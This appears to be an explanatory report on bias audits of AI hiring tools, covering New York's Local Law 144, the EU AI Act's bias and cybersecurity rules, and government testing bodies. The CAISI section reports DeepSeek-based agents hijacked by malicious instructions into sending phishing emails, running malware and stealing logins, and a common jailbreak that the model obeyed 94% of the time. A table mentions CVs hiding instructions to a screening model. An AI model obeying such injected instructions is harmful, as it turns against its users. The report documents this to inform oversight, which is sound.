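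When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 come from one group and 60 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

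The New York law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The European conformity assessment, by contrast, requires the maker of a high-risk system to show that the system meets legal requirements before selling it. A New York employer that published such a low ratio might still face a discrimination claim, which gives it a reason to prefer a flattering audit or none.

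Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find published audits from only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their software.

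Among the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the comparison is with the group with the highest selection rate. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data is a bigger problem than these inconsistencies. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, more people were missing than counted. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. For each group, they supposed that all the missing applicants belonged to it, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them:

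selected / (applied + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

For example, a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of applicants in the most selected group, so the reported impact ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. The true selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 45/150 (30%), if all 50 were Black and rejected, or as high as 95/150 (63%), if all 50 were Black and selected. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

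On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Even 28% is high enough that a published ratio of 0.9 should not be treated as conclusive.

Readers could often learn little from an audit about the employer that posted it, because auditors may pool data from all the employers that use a tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some results for tools from the vendor HireVue. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance because its example also seems to merge every position and employer into one calculation.

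An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports were based on test data. One such audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores do not depend on an applicant's group, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the tool treats real people.

### Who enforces the law?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the requirements to audit, publish and notify, while a separate commission handles discrimination itself. Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, lists penalties of $375 to $1,500 per violation, which is little for a large company unless violations add up. People can complain to the department about an employer, but applicants who do not know that software screened them are unlikely to do so. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law by the time of their 2025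 paper.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A dishonest company would want to do the same, since staying silent is easier than faking an audit.

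Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing from November, also suggests that enforcement will become stricter. The law firm says the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and lists automated decisions among the department's priorities. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

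### How a company could mislead its auditor

The 2020 audit tested pymetrics against malicious clients and considered malicious staff, but assumed the company itself was acting in good faith. Security auditors can often assume this because a company usually wants to know about holes that outsiders could use. But a company may prefer not to know that its hiring tool discriminates, or not to let others know, so the auditor's threat model should include the company paying for the audit.

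Some of the most effective tricks involve no false statements. The employer with positions X and Y could ask for a single audit of both and publish the ratio of 0.94. A vendor with one troublesome client could pool that client's data with everyone else's. Under Local Law 144, an employer could post an audit based largely on other companies' applicants.

A company can also repeat a test until it gets a favorable result. Gerchick and colleagues mention "discrimination-hacking", in which someone selects the data or models with the best figures. If a tool selects 50% of White applicants and 37.5% of Black applicants, its true impact ratio is 0.75. In a test on 100 people from each group, the measured ratio will be 0.8 or more by chance about a third of the time. A company that ran five separate tests of this size and published only the best would report a ratio of at least 0.8 almost nine times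 in ten.

Deleting a few records can be enough to change an audit's result. Position X has a ratio of 0.70 because the employer rejected 130 of its 200 Black applicants. If someone deleted 25 of those rejections as "incomplete", the selection rate would rise to 70/175, or 40%, and the ratio to exactly 0.80. The auditor would have calculated correctly from false data. Encouraging rejected applicants to leave the question about race blank would have a similar effect and be harder to call fraud.

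A company can deceive an auditor outright by showing one model and using another. Most of the pymetrics code that Wilson and colleagues examined came from past projects chosen by the company, which said it chose them at random. They also watched a data scientist build and release a model, and confirmed that the process matched the code. A company could stage such a demonstration, although nothing suggests that pymetrics did.

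A company may also look for a more lenient auditor. One auditing firm in the New York study declared whether each tool had "passed", even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool in any respect. Audits of tools that failed may have gone unpublished, so readers cannot tell whether the firm was lenient.

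### Making deception harder

An auditor who fixes the method in advance and uses more data can prevent a company from repeating small tests until one passes. With 10,000 people in each group instead of 100, a tool with a true ratio of 0.75 would almost never reach 0.8 by chance. If the auditor also had to register each test before running it, the company could not hide the bad results.

To detect deleted records, the auditor needs a second source that the suspect does not control. If the vendor supplies the data, the auditor can compare it with the employer's list of applicants. If the employer supplies it, the auditor can use the vendor's list. For position X, suppose the auditor picks 20 of the 130 rejected Black applicants at random from the independent list and looks for them in the audit data. Since 25 of the 130 are missing, the chance of catching at least one deletion is about 99%.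 The check fails if the employer and the vendor are cheating together.

A swapped model is harder to detect. Before the audit, the company could give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that is calculated from the model's file and changes if the file does. The auditor could use it to check that the model had not changed since then, but not that the company was using that model on applicants. To check that, the auditor has to compare the model's outputs with real decisions.

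Hiring models like those of pymetrics give the same answer every time for the same input. Bommasani and colleagues used this property to ask how a sample of applicants would have fared with 495 different models. An auditor could likewise rerun past applications and compare the results with the recommendations that employers received. If a second model were secretly changing one recommendation in 20, a random check of 100 applications would reveal at least one mismatch more than 99% of the time. Vendors would have to keep old models and inputs, and the method would work less well for a chatbot whose answers vary.

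Auditors can also test tools undercover. Kline, Rose and Walters sent their invented applications to employers that could not tell them from real ones, so the employers could not behave better for the test. This method suits tools that read CVs. It would be much harder to use with pymetrics, because someone has to play the games and no one knows how a typical Black or White applicant would play them.

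Greater access helps with some of these problems. Gerchick and colleagues recommend arrangements, proposed by Casper and others, under which an auditor can run any test on a system without seeing its confidential internals. The auditor could then choose what to test, but if the company hosts the system, the auditor still has to trust that the system tested is the one in use. They also recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator, keep old versions of audits online and state which version of a tool each audit covers. These measures cost little and would expose anyone who quietly replaced a bad audit with a better one.

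To prevent auditor shopping, someone other than the audited company should pick the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues suggest licensing or accrediting auditors and rewarding those who uncover bias. Accreditation alone may not be enough, since an accredited auditor still wants to be hired again next year. The Northeastern team reduced the pressure to please its client by taking its fee before delivering its findings. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors and charging companies a standard fee, but it would first need a reliable list of the companies that use these tools, which New York does not yet appear to have.

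## The EU AI Act: bias and cybersecurity in one law

New York's law makes employers audit hiring tools for bias, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether an outsider could tamper with them. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, companies that sell certain AI systems in the EU will have to examine their data for bias, protect the systems from attack, and document both in the same file.

Bias here means group bias. The Act does not define the word, but its rules target biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

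### Which systems are high-risk?

These duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU law already requires an outside check, as with many medical devices. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and some uses of face recognition. The list would cover the invented lender's model and software that searches a watchlist for a stranger's face. Annex III leaves out one-to-one verification, so a banking app that only confirms a customer's identity would fall outside it, even though such an app can protect some groups much less well than others.

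The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can decide that an Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider must document that decision and register the system. However, such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people by using personal data to evaluate them, according to *CHAPTER III*, a copy of the rules from the law firm Hannes Snellman. A résumé screener that ranks job applicants by their CVs, for example, would therefore have to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems.

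### Article 10: examining the data for bias

Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must look for bias in the data they use to train and test a system, and take steps to prevent and correct it. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and its statistical properties must suit the people on whom customers will use the system. A provider can combine datasets to meet these requirements. If the screener's first client had hired mostly young men, the company could add records from other employers.

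To test for ethnic bias, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and several other sensitive subjects, but the Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use them. An employer that buys the screener can therefore run its own test, though Article 4a does not require it to. Sex and age are not among the specially protected categories, so comparing men with women does not need the exception, though the ordinary data protection rules still apply.

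To use the data, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must replace names with codes or use similar protections, restrict and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed the data.

Several of these are ordinary, sensible security measures, since a stolen file linking job applicants to their religion could do a lot of damage. But they can make a bias test harder to check. Taken literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop an outside auditor from repeating the analysis. Deleting the data would hamper an investigator who suspected, a year later, that someone had poisoned it against one ethnic group. Davenport, the convenor of the European working group on data and bias,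 noted in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that nobody was writing a standard for these conditions at the time.

### Article 15: feedback loops and attacks

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Bias appears in the paragraph on robustness. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs.

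Suppose the screener learns from the employer's hiring decisions. A chance run of male hires leads it to recommend women a fifth less often than equally good men. The employer interviews only people the screener recommends, so it then hires fewer women. If every round of retraining cut women's relative chances by another fifth, the ratio of women's to men's chances would fall from 1 to 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51, without anyone attacking the system.

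The next paragraph of Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

Article 15 therefore covers both biased feedback loops and deliberate attacks, and Article 10 requires providers to pay special attention to the same loops when they examine their data. A recital in the amending regulation also lists both bias and third-party attacks among the risks specific to AI. But Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph does not mention bias. If a saboteur poisoned the screener's data to make it reject women, the attack would be a cybersecurity matter because of the method used, and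 the resulting bias in the data would fall under Article 10.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not clearly cover an insider, such as the lender's contractor who had permission to edit the records. But the Act's list of attacks does not specify who carries them out, so a regulator could probably still treat the contractor's changes as data poisoning. If a provider deliberately built a biased system, Article 10 and discrimination law would apply instead.

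In a legal analysis of the Act, Finck (2025) interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. Under this interpretation, a screener that has undervalued women since its first day has had no disruption, so a provider that focused on Article 15 could easily miss the bias.

### Who checks, and when?

A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets these requirements, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Who carries it out depends on the system:

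| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise usually a notified body |
| Products under EU safety law | Whoever that law specifies, which may be the manufacturer if recognised standards cover all the AI requirements |

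A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to make these assessments. The résumé screener doesn't need one. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the law's requirements, and confirms that it developed the screener as documented. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that appears on many European products, and registers the screener in an EU database.

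The technical documentation covers both bias and cybersecurity. It has to describe the training data, the cybersecurity measures and the tests, including the metrics for potentially discriminatory impact, and it has to contain signed and dated test reports. National authorities can demand it later, and equality bodies can obtain it through them when they need it for their work. If the provider makes an unplanned change that affects compliance, it has to repeat the assessment. When a screener keeps learning, the resulting changes don't require a new assessment if the first one covered them.

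If the screener meets the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The AI Act has no equivalent provision for bias.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launched its screener in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without ever complying with Article 10, though discrimination law would still apply.

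### The draft standards

The Act gives little detail on how to test for bias or attacks. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to supply that detail. Companies don't have to use them, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that any system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU cited the first such standard, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026).

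The bias and cybersecurity standards are still drafts:

| | Bias: prEN 18283 | Cybersecurity: prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the Act | Article 10 | Article 15, paragraph 5 |
| What to test | The data and the system's outputs; testing real-world outcomes is only recommended | Resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and exploitation of the model; also red teaming |
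| What to write down first | Groups at risk, a measure for each risk and the tolerated error | Assets, vulnerabilities, threats and risks |
| Progress | Open for comment from October 2026 | Published in May 2026; comments closed in July |

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body DIN's entry for the bias draft, describes the draft as covering both biased data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm. Under the draft, providers start from the traits protected by Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability, age and political opinion. They record their choices in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

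Napolitano reports that the tests presume a system unacceptable until the provider shows otherwise. Suppose the screener recommends 160 of 200 qualified men (80%) and 152 of 200 qualified women (76%), and the provider has set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The gap is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 12. A conventional test would find no significant difference, which a careless provider might treat as a pass. Under the presumption Napolitano describes, the screener fails because the true gap could be more than 10 points. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 7 points. The gap would then be statistically significant, but the screener would pass because the whole interval is within the tolerance. A provider therefore can't pass just by testing on few applicants, as it might with a conventional test.

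The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), groups measures against each type of attack under the headings prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties and does not replace requirements on data governance or fundamental rights. It supports only the paragraph of Article 15 on attacks, so biased feedback loops are outside its main subject. The German catalogue entry for the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry.

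Standards writers sometimes use security vocabulary for bias. A technical report listed by the German standards body as *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* is intended to treat "bias-related vulnerabilities", although most of these would not count as vulnerabilities under the CVE programme's definition.

### Which evidence serves both checks?

The résumé screener's provider could divide its evidence like this:

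| Evidence | Use for bias | Use for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Where each CV and hiring decision came from, and who edited it | Shows which employers and applicants the data leaves out | Helps trace tampering |
| Test data with restricted access | Makes comparisons between groups more reliable | Stops an attacker from hiding the damage |
| Checks on new data before retraining | Can reveal a feedback loop | Can reveal poisoning after release |
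| Recommendation rates for qualified people in each group | Essential | Useful only if compared before and after an attack |
| CVs containing hidden instructions to the model | Little use | Shows whether an applicant can manipulate the ranking |
| Attempts to extract past applicants' details | Little use | Shows whether the model leaks personal data |

Evidence used for both cybersecurity and bias still needs to be checked separately for each, because a log showing that records are authentic doesn't show whether the dataset includes enough older applicants. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes another draft standard, prEN 18284, which includes measures of how representative and correct a dataset is.

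The poisoning test could serve both purposes if the provider designs it carefully. Suppose testers add 200 false records to a copy of the 20,000 training records and retrain the screener. Its accuracy falls from 84% to 83.5%, but the gap between qualified men and women grows from 4 points to 13. The screener passes if the only requirement is that accuracy fall by less than one point, but it fails if the testers also apply the 10-point tolerance from the bias profile. A provider with separate teams for the two jobs should therefore make sure the security team has the bias profile.

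### Who decides what is fair?

Napolitano objects that providers choose the fairness measure, decide how large a gap to accept and, for most high-risk systems, assess themselves. Applicants have no right to know in advance which measure or gap a provider chose.

The Facebook case that Napolitano describes shows why the choice matters. In France, campaigners found that Facebook showed job adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics 6% of the time, although the adverts did not target either sex. The French equality regulator found this discriminatory, as its Dutch counterpart had. Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that the system was only meant to reach the people most likely to be interested. A company that judged its system by that aim might see the gap as a success.

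The bias draft's stated scope adds to the concern, because it includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. Defining a flaw by the developer's stated intent creates a similar problem. The list of protected traits should make it harder for a provider to ignore inconvenient groups, but the provider could still set a generous tolerance for bias.

The main reply is that no single measure suits every use, and some measures conflict. In an example based on Napolitano's, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, and the screener makes mistakes at the same rates in both:

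| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All applicants recommended | 45 of 100 (45%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Recommended applicants who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The equalized odds difference is zero. But the impact ratio is 0.53, far below the American four-fifths mark, and a recommendation is less reliable for group B. The reliability of a recommendation depends on the share of the group that is qualified, p, as well as on the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

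share of recommended people who are qualified = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If the two groups have the same error rates but different values of p, the result must differ between them, unless the screener recommends no unqualified people or no qualified people. A law that demanded equality on every measure would therefore be impossible to satisfy in most real cases. The bias draft acknowledges that providers cannot optimise every measure at once.

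This is a good argument against a single compulsory measure for all AI systems, but a weaker one for letting each provider decide alone, since a regulator could choose a default measure and tolerance for hiring and different ones for medical devices. The standards also leave room for judgement on subjects other than fairness. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft standard on risk requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The cybersecurity draft lets providers replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable if they can justify the alternative.

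Critics of the bias draft may also have to wait for changes. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote, in which case they will address comments in the next version. If the bias draft takes this route, companies could rely on the first version before anyone addresses the objections. More broadly, *Standardised bias?* questions whether it is feasible or legitimate to leave questions of fundamental rights to standards bodies.

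Secrecy would be easier to fix than disagreement about fairness. The Act already requires providers to tell employers, in the instructions for use, how accurate the screener is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Providers could publish these figures along with the fairness measure and tolerance they chose. Rejected applicants and researchers could then challenge a poor choice without seeing the model or anyone's personal data.

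## Government security bodies: is bias within their remit?

Companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe will have to document bias and cybersecurity in one file, but governments disagree about whether their security specialists should handle both. In February 2025 Britain told its AI security institute not to focus on bias. Three months later, security agencies from four countries, including Britain, listed bias as a risk to AI data. That September an American testing centre measured political bias and resistance to attack in the same study. These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because each body means something different by bias.

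### Advice from four countries' security agencies

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The document gives advice on protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI. It covers risks from the data supply chain, "maliciously modified data", and data drift, which is a change over time in the inputs a system receives.

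The agencies list statistical bias under the heading "maliciously modified data", just before deliberate disinformation. The heading fits poorly because bias needs no malice, and the agencies themselves trace it to quirks in training data and to how people sample and collect it. They also note that unintentional errors and duplicates can affect security. So they don't treat bias as an attack, but a reader who relied on the heading might look for an attacker.

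The agencies call a system biased when it shows "systematically inaccurate behavior", and a footnote distinguishes this from random error, as Schwartz and colleagues do. They recommend four remedies:

1. Audit the training data regularly for problems that could make the system systematically inaccurate.
2. Use data that represents all the relevant information on a topic, and keep the training, development and evaluation sets separate.
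3. Find and deal with edge cases, the unusual inputs that make a model malfunction.
4. Keep a repository of biased outputs, and use it to improve the audits and to retrain the model so as to "undo" some of the bias.

This is reasonable advice on statistical bias, but someone following it could miss group bias when the errors for men and women cancel out, as they did for the invented lender. An audit would find the problem only if somebody compared women with men, and none of the four remedies includes that comparison. The repository depends on people noticing biased outputs, but people rarely recognise bias from a single refused loan.

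The advice on poisoning may work against the second remedy. The NSA and its partners recommend using software that looks for "statistically deviant patterns" to remove poisoned records before training. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that defences against poisoning also removed genuine examples from minorities. An organisation that followed the advice could therefore end up with less representative data, and the agencies do not discuss this conflict.

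They do offer a rule of thumb that gradual changes in performance suggest ordinary drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise the model. This is a useful first check, but it could miss an attacker who keeps overall accuracy steady, as Chan and Tong's attacker tries to do. It could also raise a false alarm if performance changed abruptly because a lender had taken over another bank's customers.

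The paragraph on statistical bias also cites US Executive Order 14179. According to the agencies, the order requires American government bodies to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Ideological bias is a different problem from statistical bias, because a chatbot can be slanted even if every fact it gives is accurate. Using representative data, as the agencies recommend, might help with ideological bias, but they suggest no test for political slant. The order has no force in Britain, Australia or New Zealand, although their agencies also signed the document.

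### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a much wider brief. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute invited grant applications on societal risks, including the possibility that AI in transport or emergency services would reinforce existing biases.

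In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He argued that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected such a body to concentrate on them. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

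The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle wrote that the science and technology department was dealing with these issues through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for bias and discrimination.

In a written statement from the same day, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle puts free speech and "deciding what counts as bias" outside the core of the institute's work. This exclusion is narrower than the letter's. The institute could still measure a gap between two groups' error rates and leave it to someone else to decide whether the gap was discrimination, whereas the letter seems to discourage even measuring it.

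Kyle also said in his statement that the team had always focused on security, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, told the press much the same. Sunak's brief and the grants Meyer describes show that bias was also part of the work, even if security may well have been most of it, so the change was more than a new name.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, feared that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, the biggest internet platforms would decide that instead.

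Birtwistle also thought it unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with these harms. Meyer had asked the government who would monitor bias in AI and had received no answer by the time of publication. Kyle partly answered that question in a letter ten days later. He described one programme that supports people who develop remedies and another that promotes safe adoption across the economy. Neither description includes testing the leading models for bias, which the institute was well placed to do because it works directly with the companies that build them.

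Kyle listed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as one of the institute's partners. Three months later, the centre co-wrote the advice that names statistical bias as a risk. The two positions are compatible, because Kyle was excluding disputes about discrimination and free speech, while the centre was warning about inaccurate data. According to NIST, the institute has since worked with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI does test for one kind of bias.

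### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, part of NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models and to assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI. CAISI's interest in political bias comes from the assessment of foreign influence. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first results, from September 2025, for three DeepSeek models and four American ones.

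Two of the tests involved attacks. In the first, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In the second, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

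In its political test, which involved no attack, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions on subjects such as Chinese history and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

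CAISI presents the political and security results side by side but doesn't show that one causes the other, a link CrowdStrike looked for in the code R1 writes. The harms also differ, since a hijacked agent can steal from its user within minutes, while a slanted answer mainly matters if many people read and believe it.

The political test is also one-sided. It measures only agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, so a model that repeated every misleading claim from Washington could get a perfect score. That suits a study of foreign influence but makes it a poor test of political bias in general. NIST describes CAISI as a key element in its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the results by claiming that "American AI dominates". None of this makes the figures wrong. Another laboratory could repeat the jailbreak test fairly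 easily, but it could repeat the political test only if it agreed with CAISI about which narratives are misleading.

CAISI repeated the political test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, released in December 2025, reports a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English could easily have concluded that the model had little political bias. CAISI had added questions and narratives since September, so these scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones.

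NIST treats the score as a measure of censorship, but agreeing with talking points isn't quite the same as being censored. A model that refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings would be heavily censored, yet it might agree with few talking points because it said so little. The Kimi summary also gives results for the political test but none for hijacking or jailbreaks, the security tests that accompanied it in September.

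CAISI's next major report on DeepSeek, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), left out both. It covers only capability and cost, and puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier. NIST gives no reason for the change. If CAISI still regards political narratives as a security concern, the omission is odd, because this was the most capable Chinese model it had tested at the time.

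*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a broader test by the private testing firm Vals AI, which put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, in several languages and with different descriptions of the user. Some Chinese models criticised their government freely. GLM-5.3 Flash, asked whether China violates human rights, answered "Yes" and began listing the evidence. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, it describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Stating that standpoint is useful because any test of political lean needs one.

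### Ideological bias in US government purchasing

The US government also has rules on political bias in the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo from the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply it. Contracts for language models must address two principles:

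- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Its developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

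The word "intentionally" excludes cases where a developer's training data happened to lean one way, whereas the data security agencies count a systematic error as bias whatever caused it. An agency that sees only a model's outputs would struggle to tell intentional bias from accidental bias, much as an investigator struggles to distinguish poisoned data from skewed data.

Neither principle requires anyone to compare demographic groups. A model that gave women less accurate answers than it gave men might violate the truth-seeking principle, but only because the answers were inaccurate.

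At a minimum, Vought requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, including the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts, and details of any changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. That last request would cover the training that CrowdStrike suspects DeepSeek did to satisfy Chinese rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

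The memo exempts national security systems but encourages their owners to follow it where practicable. It covers security staff elsewhere in government. Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) sent a letter on the principles in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

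Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both points seem fair, because the minimum documents all come from the vendor or developer, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, or at the latest before extending them.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, then drafted its own contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the draft, among them its use of the "unbiased AI principles". The final version took effect on 19 October 2026, but formal rulemaking is still to come, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause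 applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses AI internally.

The final clause is less strict about ideology. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, as had the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report any material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs within seven days.

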